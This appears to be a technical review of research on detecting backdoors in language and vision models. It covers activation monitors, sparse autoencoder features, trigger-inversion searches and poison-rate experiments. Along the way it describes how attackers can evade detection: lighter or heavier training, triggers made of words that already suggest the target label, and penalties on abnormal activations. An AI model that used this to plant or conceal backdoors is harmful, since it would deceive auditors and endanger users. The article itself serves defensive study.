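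Even a detector calibrated only on clean inputs has nothing to flag until an input triggers the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues looked for a trace of the backdoor without the trigger by measuring the size of the refusal direction, which reflects how differently a model processes harmful and harmless requests. In three of six models, the direction was slightly smaller in the middle layers of the backdoored versions than in the clean one, but the researchers judged the difference unusable for detection. They argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present. Lelle's weight statistics are a partial exception, but they describe the weights, not the activations on ordinary inputs.

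An auditor therefore has to run more ordinary inputs to encounter a rarer trigger. At the frequencies Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted in WildChat, an auditor would need about 1,600 conversation rounds for a 95% chance of including "dormant" at least once, and about 71,000 for "petrichor". A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 700 clean rounds among those 71,000, along with perhaps three that contain the word. As with the weight-based monitor, a string that only the attacker types would appear only during an attack.

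Topics are easier to cover, since an auditor can collect prompts on hundreds of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was Harry Potter. The researchers divided their prompts into 518 groups of ten and scored each group for unusual activations. The Harry Potter group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor was still unstable and often went off on prompts without the trigger. The group's score kept rising until the backdoor became stable.

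The top 5% of 518 groups is about 26, few enough for a person to examine. But the test measures the effect of longer training, not more poisoned examples. It also depends on having a group on the right topic, and prompts sorted by topic would be unlikely to include a citation as specific as Lelle's "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

### Detection at different poison rates

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested a detector, CleanSight, at different poison rates. CleanSight monitors running models that answer questions about images and protects them against visual triggers, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture.

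CleanSight measures attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. It relies on the finding that a visual trigger draws attention away from the user's question and towards the image. For each attention unit in three middle layers, CleanSight divides the attention on the image by the attention on the question. It compares these ratios with their averages and standard deviations on 200 clean examples, and flags inputs that deviate more than 99% of the clean ones do. It then blocks the parts of the image that receive too much attention.

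The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples and varied only the poisoned share. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate without the defence, followed by the share of triggered inputs that CleanSight flagged.

| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Patch | Blended image | Invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98.8%, 100% |
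| 300 | 10% | 98.8%, 100% | 92.6%, 100% | 37.1%, 100% |
| 30 | 1% | 100%, 100% | 87.5%, 97% | 57.0%, 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0%, not reported | 0%, not reported | 0%, not reported |

Wherever a backdoor worked, CleanSight detected all or nearly all of the triggered inputs, with false positive rates between 1% and 7%. A poison rate of 0.1% installed no backdoor, so there was nothing to detect. CleanSight flagged every input with the invisible pattern even when the attack succeeded only 37% of the time. The trigger had evidently altered the model's attention on many inputs without changing its answer.

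The signal was also hard to remove deliberately. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained further backdoors with a penalty for abnormal attention, CleanSight still flagged 92% to 100% of triggered inputs. In some cases the penalty weakened the attack considerably.

The experiment did not test any poison counts between 3 and 30. The backdoor did not work at all with 3 poisoned examples and worked most of the time with 30, so a weak backdoor somewhere in between might have escaped detection. The training set also stayed the same size, so the poison count and the poison rate fell together and their effects can't be separated. Finally, the visual trigger competed with a written question for attention, which has no obvious counterpart in a text-only model.

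*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found evidence of the opposite in language models. Detectors of unusual activations caught less as the number of poisoned examples fell, and their performance followed this number more closely than the poison rate. However, the backdoors also became less reliable.

The two results are compatible if detection depends on how firmly the model has learned the backdoor. CleanSight's tests went from backdoors that mostly worked to no backdoor, with nothing in between, but a backdoor that weakened gradually would give a detector progressively less to find. This would also explain why detection is linked more closely to the number of poisoned examples than to their share of the training data. The number largely determines whether a model learns a backdoor, and the amount of clean data has no direct effect on a detector that examines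 only the finished model. If detection does work this way, an attacker who hides 250 poisoned examples in a larger dataset makes them harder to find there, but gains little against a monitor that is running when someone uses the trigger.

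## Looking for the trigger in dictionary features

A single number in a model's activations rarely has one meaning. It may rise with legal language, French text and numbered lists, so an auditor can't identify a trigger from the raw numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a few active features from a large dictionary, and many of those features match a concept that a person can name. The auditor can then search thousands of features, instead of testing one direction with a linear probe, and might find the trigger if one of them represents it.

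### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder on the recordings. The model itself doesn't change. For the activations *r* of one token, the first half of the autoencoder, called the encoder, computes

*z* = σ(*E*(*r* − *b*))

Here *b* is a learned offset, *E* is a learned matrix with one row for each dictionary feature, and σ sets negative and small values to zero. Each number in *z* is the strength of one feature, and most of them are zero. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activations:

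*r̂* = *Gz* + *b*

Each column of the matrix *G* is the direction that one feature contributes. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has activations. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 features for a model with 4,096 activations per layer.

Training has to make *r̂* resemble *r* while keeping few features active. In the formulation that *Position* (2025) gives, the autoencoder minimises

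‖*r* − *r̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ. Instead of using the second term, some newer designs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and both equal 7. A dictionary with one feature for each activation can rebuild them by setting both features to 7, for a penalty of 14λ. A third feature with the direction (0.7, 0.7) can rebuild them alone at a strength of 10, for a penalty of 10λ. Training tends to add the third feature if the combination is common enough to justify using one of the dictionary's features for it. If it isn't, the autoencoder can still rebuild the activations perfectly, but neither of the two active features is specific to the combination, so a rare trigger could go unnoticed.

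### One feature in four conditions

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, 2026) used public autoencoders to examine backdoors in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models sorted news articles, judged film reviews or handled harmful requests, and the trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a writing style. Half of the attacks relabelled the poisoned examples, as Lelle's did. In the other half, the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label, so every label stayed correct.

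The researchers ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. In each of these four conditions, they measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct label. They then split the total change in the margin into three parts. The trigger effect is the change from adding the trigger to the clean model's input. The weight effect is the change from swapping in the poisoned model while leaving the trigger out. The interaction is the rest of the change when both are present.

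The margin rose by 18.7 for a phrase trigger in Gemma's news classifier with relabelled poison, which multiplies the odds of the attacker's label over the right one by about 130 million. The trigger effect was 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.6, and the weight effect was close to zero. The interaction was therefore 18.2, or 97% of the total. It made up 86.6% of the total for the rare token and 89.1% for the writing style.

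These high shares follow largely from what a backdoor is, so they are less informative than which features carry the interaction. Zeng and colleagues ranked features by how much they changed the margin and sorted the top ones into four types. The table gives the average strength of one example of each type.

| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
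|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

In the first row, the trigger alone changes the feature's strength by −0.1, and so do the poisoned weights alone. Together they change it by 13.6. Subtracting the two separate changes gives an interaction of 13.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 13.8. A feature counted as an interaction feature if its strength with both the trigger and the poisoned weights was more than twice its strength in each other condition, after 0.5 was added to each of those other strengths. The threshold here was 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2, and the feature's strength was well above it at 14.1.

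The public autoencoders were trained without these backdoors, so the feature probably represents something in ordinary text that the backdoor uses. Its dictionary label, if it has one, might not refer to the trigger.

### The same features without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can fill in only the two columns for inputs without it, and the first of these requires a matched clean model. Between those columns, the interaction feature goes from 0.5 to 0.4, which looks unremarkable. The suppressed and mixed features each change by less than a fifth. Only the weight-modified feature stands out, because it more than triples on ordinary inputs.

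Such features were a minority. In Gemma's news classifiers, they made up 1 to 9 of the 60 most influential features when the attacker had relabelled the poison, and 8 to 18 when the labels were correct. Across all models and tasks, the ranges were 0 to 12 for relabelled poison and 0 to 19 for correctly labelled poison. Poison with correct labels may therefore be somewhat easier to notice without the trigger, although it is harder to spot by reading the training data.

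Even these counts overstate what an auditor could find without knowing the trigger, because Zeng and colleagues chose the 60 features by comparing ordinary inputs with triggered ones. Such an auditor would have to pick out a handful of altered features from a dictionary of 131,000, many of which might also differ between two clean models. A weight-modified feature also responds to ordinary inputs, so it may show that training changed the model but reveals little about the trigger.

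The results for Llama are especially sensitive to the settings. With the main settings, 11.1% of the influential features in its relabelled attacks were weight-modified. Changing the required ratio from 2 to 1.5 or 2.5 reduced that share to 0.4% or zero, and examining the top 10 or 20 features on each side of the ranking instead of the top 30 reduced it to zero. The shares for Gemma and Qwen varied much less, from 7% to 12% for Gemma and from 2% to 7% for Qwen.

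Their full results also allow a rough comparison of trigger types. With relabelled poison, rare tokens left an average of 3.8 weight-modified features per model, compared with 5.3 for phrases and 5.7 for styles. With correct labels, the order reversed, with averages of 9.3 for rare tokens, 6.9 for phrases and 6.0 for styles. Rare tokens therefore didn't leave a consistently stronger or weaker trace on ordinary inputs than the other triggers did. The three types of trigger also differ in length and form, so even a consistent difference would have been hard to attribute to rarity.

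### Resetting suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues also used the dictionary to disable backdoors. They compared each feature's average strength on incoming inputs with its average on a small clean set. For the features whose averages differed most, they then substituted the values from a reference model. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, the attack success rate fell to 15.4% or less in every setting, usually from above 90%. The rate remained as high as 28.2% when the reference was only the original base model.

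The method can be used without knowing the trigger, but it requires many triggered inputs. If every incoming input contained the trigger, the interaction feature's average would rise from 0.4 to 14.1. If one input in a thousand did, the average would rise only to about 0.414, and the feature might not appear on the list. The published figures are also the best the researchers obtained without much loss of accuracy, and choosing the best setting requires triggered inputs to test on.

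### Recognising the trigger and causing the behaviour

Antoun and colleagues studied backdoors that came from pretraining, using models from the French-English family described in *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025). After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French, and another Latin phrase switches them to German. Godey and colleagues planted 25,600 poisoned documents for each phrase in 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training text, and the models saw each document once. The documents for one phrase would make up less than 0.003% of the 8-billion-parameter model's training text even if each filled its 4,096-token window. The phrases worked on about 90% of test texts in the smallest model and on 98% to 99% in the two larger ones.

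In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that such a backdoor shares attention heads (the separate units inside attention blocks) with normal language processing, instead of having its own machinery that would be easy to isolate. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, while chance would usually produce no overlap. They conclude that detectors of unusual activations may miss the backdoor because it works through the model's normal parts.

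That conclusion needs a qualification, because a backdoor that makes a model write French must eventually use the parts that write French, even if it starts in an unusual way. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the model recognises the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. A feature that responds only to the trigger could exist there, even if the later processing is ordinary.

Antoun and colleagues looked for such features by comparing 5,000 prompts ending in the trigger with requests for translation and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. They scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall on the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it). F1 is 1 when both are perfect and low when either is low.

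In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features recognised the trigger with an F1 of 1.0 in the outputs of the attention blocks, the outputs of the MLP blocks, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which all the blocks add. But removing the attention or MLP features lowered the rate of language switching by at most 4 percentage points. Removing the selected residual-stream features cut French continuations from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to zero.

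In the reverse test, adding one residual feature to prompts without the trigger made the model write French 89% of the time, but no feature in the same set of runs made it write German. The researchers suggest that the model is too weak in German, which was less than 1% of its training text, for a single feature to make it write the language. In the last layer, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, and removing the selected features there didn't reduce the switching. By that layer, the switch to French had apparently already happened, and the features reflected ordinary French output.

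An auditor who wants to detect the trigger could therefore use features that would be useless for repair. It is less certain that these features respond only to the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues had compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, but the controls in *LLM Forensics* contained no such phrases, so a feature that responds to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English text could score almost perfectly. One residual feature did respond to both the French and the German trigger, with an F1 of 0.999 for each.

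### A trigger that is rare in the autoencoder's data

Rarity affects this method in two ways. The amount of poison determines how well the model learns the backdoor, and the autoencoder's training text determines whether the trigger gets a feature. The second effect follows from the penalty in the training formula. In the example with two activations, the extra feature lowers the penalty by 4λ each time its combination occurs. A feature for a combination that occurs in 0.02% of the text therefore lowers the total penalty by a fiftieth as much as a feature for one that occurs in 1%, and common concepts compete for the same places in the dictionary.

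By 2024, researchers who trained dictionaries for large language models had noticed that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be to include it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) treats the poor coverage of rare concepts as a basic limitation and proposes training autoencoders on particular subjects. This helps an auditor who knows which subject to choose.

Newer work on image models suggests that a larger dictionary is not always better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested how well features match concepts that people had labelled. For one rare concept, a bird with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved showed the attribute. One autoencoder design matched concepts best with 512 features and got worse beyond that, while another kept improving up to 2,048. Larger dictionaries also score higher by chance,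 since even an untrained autoencoder finds more apparent matches when it has more features.

Antoun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for triggers, because they varied the autoencoder's training data while keeping the backdoored model the same. They trained autoencoders on text in which none, about 0.02% or about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. The table gives F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The top row shows the best score reported for autoencoders trained without triggers. The other two rows cover only the researchers' default autoencoder design and show the best score, with the median in brackets, over twelve autoencoders that differed in size, sparsity and the activations they covered.

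| Examples with a trigger | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 | not reported |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 (0.32) | 0.95 (0.70) | 0.30 (0.13) | 0.27 (0.10) |
| About 1% | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.74 (0.11) |

The best score rises with the trigger's share in every column. In layer 15, the benefit is clearer in the median, as a typical autoencoder went from having no good feature for the French trigger at 0.02% to having a perfect one at 1%. In layer 26, a larger share helped the best autoencoder but hardly changed the typical one. The best autoencoder of another design scored 0.96 in that layer for both languages when 1% of the examples had triggers, but the median for that design was below 0.1.

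Dictionary size mattered too, at least for the attention blocks in layer 15. With triggers in 1% of the examples, the best French feature scored 0.37 in the dictionaries of 32,768 features and 1.00 in those of 131,072. Even the feature that scored 0.37 was active on nearly every triggered prompt and on only about one ordinary token in 6,000. But if the trigger occurred once in a million tokens of real traffic, that feature would produce about 170 false activations for every true one.

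The scores of 0.82 and 0.91 without any triggers in the data are surprisingly high. Existing features for Latin words or for a change of language might explain them. The scores don't show that an auditor could find the trigger, because the researchers needed triggered prompts to learn which features scored well. Without those prompts, an auditor would have to go through the dictionary's 131,072 features. At one minute per feature, this would take a person about a year of full-time work, though a language model could do much of the reading.

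The autoencoders trained without triggers also lost much of the backdoor's signal. In layer 15, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction *r̂* from the autoencoders whose features were best at inducing French or German. The triggers then produced French only 16% of the time and German never. The signal was evidently in the part of the activations that these autoencoders failed to reconstruct. An auditor who looked only at the features would miss it, so the reconstruction error is also worth checking.

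An auditor who samples training data at random is unlikely to find triggered examples at a rate of even 0.02%. The autoencoders trained on 4 billion tokens, so at 0.02% they saw roughly 800 triggered examples if each one filled the training window. A random sample of 4 billion tokens from the 4 trillion that trained the model would contain about 26 of the 25,600 documents for each trigger. If 250 documents had been enough for the attacker, as they were for Souly and colleagues in smaller training sets, the sample would contain none about 78% of the time.

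A trigger made of common words wouldn't have this problem, since the dictionary would almost certainly have features for them. But those features would also be active on ordinary text, and nothing about them would point to a backdoor. The auditor needs a feature for the unusual combination of words, and that combination may be as rare as an invented word.

### No test of the amount of poison

Neither of the two main studies varies the amount of poison. Zeng and colleagues don't give a poison rate for their attacks, in the main text or the appendices. Antoun and colleagues used models with 25,600 documents for every trigger. They also tried Apertus, another family of open models, whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice. The trigger didn't work reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples. That fits the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 100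 documents weren't enough, but it leaves no weak backdoor to compare with a strong one.

It is therefore unknown whether a backdoor planted with fewer examples leaves weaker features when it works equally well. There is some reason to expect this near the installation threshold, because the encoder sets small values to zero. A weakly learned trigger could shift the raw activations slightly and still leave every dictionary feature at zero. A test would need copies of one model, each trained with a different number of poisoned examples, and autoencoders that all saw the trigger equally often.

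## Reconstructing the trigger by search

An auditor who has no triggered prompts can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for it, which is called trigger inversion. If adding a few neutral words makes a model label nearly every hostile film review as positive, the model probably has a backdoor, and those words may be its trigger. The search needs only the model's weights, some idea of the behaviour, and a small set of clean inputs.

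### Following gradients through text

For a text classifier, Yan and colleagues describe the goal as finding the text *t* that minimises a loss:

*L*(*t*) = average of −ln *p*(target | *x* + *t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's target label, *x* is a clean input with a different label, and *x* + *t* is the same input with the candidate text attached. The loss is zero if the probability is 100% on every input, 0.69 if it is always 50%, and 4.6 if it is always 1%. An auditor who doesn't know the target label repeats the search for each possible label.

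In an image, the search can adjust every pixel slightly, and the gradient shows which adjustments lower the loss fastest. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because there is no word halfway between "ledger" and "tally". One solution is HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which word replacements would lower the loss most. *Patronus* (2025) uses HotFlip in its search.

DBS and PICCOLO, the two inversion methods that Yan and colleagues tested, search instead among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Embeddings can change gradually. DBS starts with a blend of many tokens at each position and moves it towards a single real token, while PICCOLO searches for whole words. The auditor then judges the model by how low the loss fell and how often the reconstructed text works as a trigger.

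### A shallow minimum or a narrow one

The search can reach the true trigger and still fail if the loss there isn't low enough to stand out. This is likely when training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Clean models also have words that push them towards a label, so a modest effect doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

The opposite problem is a minimum that is deep but very narrow. Suppose a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. The auditor can find the words one at a time, in at most 150,000 trials, if each correct word lowers the loss on its own. But if only the complete phrase has any effect, the auditor has 125 trillion phrases to try and no gradient to guide the search.

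More poisoned data should make the minimum deeper, at least until the backdoor works reliably. It may also make the minimum wider, as it did in Lelle's adapters, but very long training may narrow it.

### Lighter and heavier training

Yan and colleagues tested both possibilities on RoBERTa-Base, a small language model that they trained to classify film reviews or detect hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They tested DBS, PICCOLO and a classifier that uses only statistics of a model's weights. They developed this classifier on 100 models, half of them backdoored. On a standard benchmark of 140 models, the three methods caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

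Default training used 3% poison and stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%. Lighter training followed the same stopping rule with 0.5% poison and a lower learning rate. Heavier training also used 3% poison but ran much longer at a higher learning rate.

Each cell in the table gives percentages for default, lighter and heavier training, in that order. The last three columns show the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

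| Task and trigger | Attack success | DBS | PICCOLO | Weight classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, rare word | 91, 79, 100 | 100, 100, 90 | 95, 50, 100 | 100, 60, 0 |
| Hate speech, sentence | 98, 91, 100 | 90, 55, 33 | 45, 35, 13 | 100, 95, 0 |
| Hate speech, structure | 88, 78, 100 | 80, 15, 7 | 45, 35, 47 | 100, 90, 0 |
| Film reviews, rare word | 78, 75, 100 | 90, 50, 66 | 5, 0, 93 | 5, 40, 33 |
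| Film reviews, sentence | 90, 74, 100 | 65, 30, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 85, 33 |
| Film reviews, structure | 75, 75, 75 | 25, 30, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 45, 95, 33 |

Lighter and heavier training each made detection harder than default training did in 12 of the 18 comparisons. For the two inversion methods alone, lighter training lowered the detection rate in 8 of 12 comparisons and heavier training lowered it in 7. In two of the remaining comparisons, the rate could not fall because PICCOLO detected none of the models even with default training.

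Lighter training also weakened the backdoors, by 3 to 16 percentage points in five of the six settings, so part of the drop in detection may reflect less effective attacks. But this can't explain all of it. In a repeat of the hate-speech experiment with the sentence trigger on another model, Electra-Base, lighter training reduced attack success only from 100% to 96%, while detection fell from 55% to 17% for DBS and from 100% to 22% for PICCOLO.

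The main experiment can't show how much of this was due to the poison rate, because the learning rate fell too. In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the poison rate at 10% and added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label. With lighter training, the detection rate still fell from 70% to 30% for DBS and from 75% to 60% for PICCOLO, while attack success fell from 95% to 79%. A lower learning rate can therefore make a backdoor harder to find even when the amount of poison stays the same.

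### Checking the explanation

Yan and colleagues explain the failures by plotting the loss around the true sentence trigger. The loss at the trigger was about 0.6 in a model with default training but about 5.0 in a lightly trained model, so a search of the lightly trained model could reach the trigger and reject it as ineffective. In the heavily trained model, the loss was almost flat over a large area around the trigger, so the search had little slope to guide it.

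The figure of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the reported attack success. In a task with two labels, an attack succeeds on an input when the target label's probability exceeds 50%, which means a loss below 0.69. After lighter training, the sentence trigger succeeded on 74% of film reviews. For the average loss to be 5.0, the other 26% would need an average loss above 17, which corresponds to a target label probability below one in 20 million. The plot is for hate speech according to the paper's text, but for film reviews according to its caption. For hate speech, where the trigger succeeded on 91% of inputs, the mismatch would be larger.

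The plotted model may have been unrepresentative, or the researchers may have calculated the loss differently for the plot. Lighter training still plausibly left a higher loss, since the trigger also succeeded less often. Yan and colleagues attribute the high loss to stopping training early, but the default models followed the same stopping rule. The lower learning rate and smaller amount of poison may have contributed to the high loss by making the attack success rate rise more gradually, so that it overshot the 70% mark by less.

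Heavier training didn't always hide the trigger either. For the rare word in film reviews, it raised PICCOLO's detection rate from 5% to 93%. A single word is much easier to search for than a sentence, even if similar words don't activate the backdoor. Yan and colleagues add that sentence and structure triggers contain common words that also appear in clean text and obscure the trigger. A single rare word is therefore easier for an auditor to find, but it differs from these triggers in length as well as rarity.

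The weight classifier failed for a different reason. Its examples came from models with ordinary training settings, and the heavily trained models resembled neither the clean nor the backdoored ones. It caught every hate-speech backdoor after default training and none after heavier training, although heavier training changed the weights much more. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the same kind of classifier caught 77% of backdoored models after default training, 17% after lighter training and 7% after heavier training, although all three versions of the attack worked more than 90% of the time. Yan and colleagues suggest adding heavily trained models to the classifier's examples.

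### Changing the poison rate with the same recipe

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, came closer to isolating the poison rate. They used one training recipe on several small models and chose two poison rates, a lower one at which the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and a higher one meant to raise its success above 95%. Typically, the lower rate was 1% for relabelled poison and 5% for correctly labelled poison, and the higher rate was double that. The trigger was either the rare token "mb" or the phrase "Tell me seriously".

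The search tries actual tokens instead of following gradients. It scores each candidate by its margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label, averaged over clean inputs. A low margin means the candidate pushes the model strongly towards the target. But ordinary words can also do this. In a film-review model with a poison rate of 0.5%, "Effective" had the lowest margin for the positive label, while "Seriously", the most distinctive word of the trigger, ranked only 830th of about 30,000 tokens.

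The researchers therefore penalise candidates that change the activations in the same direction as genuine examples of the target label would:

score = margin + λ × similarity

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Lower is better, so "seriously" moves to second place. The search keeps the 20 best tokens, pairs each of them with all other tokens in both orders, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues adding tokens until another one improves the score only slightly.

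The table shows totals for the four combinations of model and task that the researchers tested at both rates. A detection counts only if the method also identified the right target label.

| Result | Lower poison rate | Higher poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models caught by Li and colleagues' search | 143 of 160 | 155 of 160 |
| Backdoored models caught by PICCOLO | 84 of 160 | 102 of 160 |
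| Backdoored models caught by DBS | 46 of 160 | 60 of 160 |
| Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered by Li and colleagues' search | 208 of 240 | 229 of 240 |
| Copies of "mb" recovered by Li and colleagues' search | 77 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

All three methods caught more models at the higher rate. Of 40 clean models, the new search wrongly flagged 3, PICCOLO 6 and DBS 34. The DBS results are weak evidence because a method that flags almost every model will identify some target labels by luck.

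Attack success rose with the poison rate, usually from 82–90% to 92–100%, which makes their effects on detection hard to separate. One exception was Flan-T5-large, a model that follows written instructions, where relabelled poison with the trigger "mb" worked essentially every time at both 1% and 2%. Doubling the rate still raised the number of models caught from 8 to 10 for the new search, from 6 to 8 for PICCOLO and from 5 to 9 for DBS. This suggests that extra poison can make a backdoor easier to find even after its success rate has reached its maximum, but there were only ten models at each rate.

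An earlier experiment, in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), shows no sign of such a trend. The researchers planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in smaller Flan-T5 models at rates of 0.5%, 0.8% and 1%, and the attack always succeeded. Their search ranked "seriously" fifth, second and fifth among single tokens, respectively. The experiment used one model at each rate, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it shows that a search can find part of the trigger at 0.5%.

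### Which triggers a search can reach

At the lower poison rates, Li and colleagues recovered 96% of the rare tokens and 87% of the tokens in the phrase. The phrase is both longer and more ordinary, so we can't attribute the difference to natural frequency alone. PICCOLO also did better with the rare token, detecting 112 of the 160 models with "mb" and 74 of the 160 with the phrase across both poison rates. Its word list didn't include "mb", so it must have found other text with a similar effect. A search can therefore reveal that a model has a backdoor without identifying the planted trigger.

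A search can also miss a trigger made of words that naturally suggest the target label. Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger to make models classify film reviews as positive. The attack always succeeded, but their search detected none of the ten models, because it includes a penalty designed to reject such words. It detected all ten when the trigger was "magnificent" alone.

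This disguise makes the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor less specific, so ordinary users would be more likely to set it off by accident. In the models trained on that trigger, other positive words such as "excellent" succeeded as triggers 42% of the time in the median case and up to 73% of the time. In the models trained on "Tell me seriously", the corresponding figures were 13% and 34%.

Building a trigger one token at a time makes it practical to search for longer triggers, but only if parts of the trigger have some effect on their own. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the token search took nearly a day (about 1,400 minutes), while PICCOLO took an hour and DBS took eight minutes. By the researchers' formula, searching for four tokens instead of three would take about 1.8 times as long. If no part of the trigger worked alone, the right token might never enter the list of 20, so the longer search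 could still fail.

### Evidence from image models

Low poison rates also seem to make inversion harder in image models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested image classifiers at the lowest poison rates that still produced strong attacks. UNICORN, an inversion method, caught 54% of backdoors of one type at a 0.1% poison rate, compared with a reported 95% at 5%. Another method, BTI-DBF, caught 72%, compared with a reported 100%. The higher figures come from the methods' original papers, so the poison rate may not be the only difference. Neural Cleanse, an older inversion method, still caught 90% of these backdoors at 0.1%.

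In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) directly varied the poison rate in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The trigger was a small stop sign added to the initial noise, which made the model produce a picture of a pink hat. At a poison rate of about 10%, two older inversion methods did poorly at reconstructing a working trigger, while their own did fairly well. All three improved as the rate rose towards 50%. The test covered only one trigger and one target, and a higher poison rate generally strengthens the attack too.

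The trigger that Truong and Le reconstructed worked better than the planted one in nearly half of their wider experiments. They also showed that an attacker can improve a planted trigger in this way. After five passes of backdoor training, an improved trigger worked about as well as the original did after 100. An auditor might therefore find strong evidence of a backdoor whose planted trigger works only occasionally. If text models behave similarly, a reconstructed trigger's success rate is an unreliable measure of how well the planted one works.

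### When the search finds a jailbreak

These classifiers choose from a short list of labels, but Hughes and colleagues tested trigger searches mostly on models that write free text, where the feared behaviour is harder to specify. Besides the attacks involving Joe Biden and Elon Musk, their ToxScreen benchmark includes backdoors that make a model label harmful prompts as safe or answer in a very negative tone. Other triggers include the token "pls", a sentence about the year and the slang of young internet users. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

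Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is a standard tool for finding jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to comply with harmful requests even if it has no backdoor. Hughes and colleagues used it to search for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", but it found general-purpose jailbreaks rather than the trigger.

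This failure can happen even when the trigger's minimum is deep and wide. A jailbreak satisfies the search's objective as well as the trigger does, so if the model has many jailbreaks and only one trigger, the search will probably reach a jailbreak first.

### Looking up every token

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

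The test shows that a trigger can stand out if an auditor tries it. It doesn't show that an auditor would have tried it, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Qwen3 has more than 150,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token at most 16% of the time.

An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger, but testing every combination of tokens quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. The table is based on a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 150 prompts per candidate trigger and a computer that produces 1,000 responses per second.

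| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 22.5 billion | 107 years |
| 3 | 3.4 quadrillion | 16 million years |

A rare token takes no longer to test than a common one, so natural frequency doesn't affect how long a complete search takes. But tokenisers often split rare words into several tokens, so a search of single tokens would miss them. An auditor could instead test a list of 500,000 dictionary words, which would take about 21 hours at the same speed. The list would include words such as "petrichor", but not an invented string or Lelle's "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Testing part of such a phrase might still reveal it, as "RFC" probably would have in Lelle's Qwen adapters.

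A first-place ranking also means little if most candidates work. The trigger ranked first in one Qwen3 model, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe. Jailbreaks can also outrank the trigger, which came 23rd in one OLMo model and 345th in another Qwen3 model.

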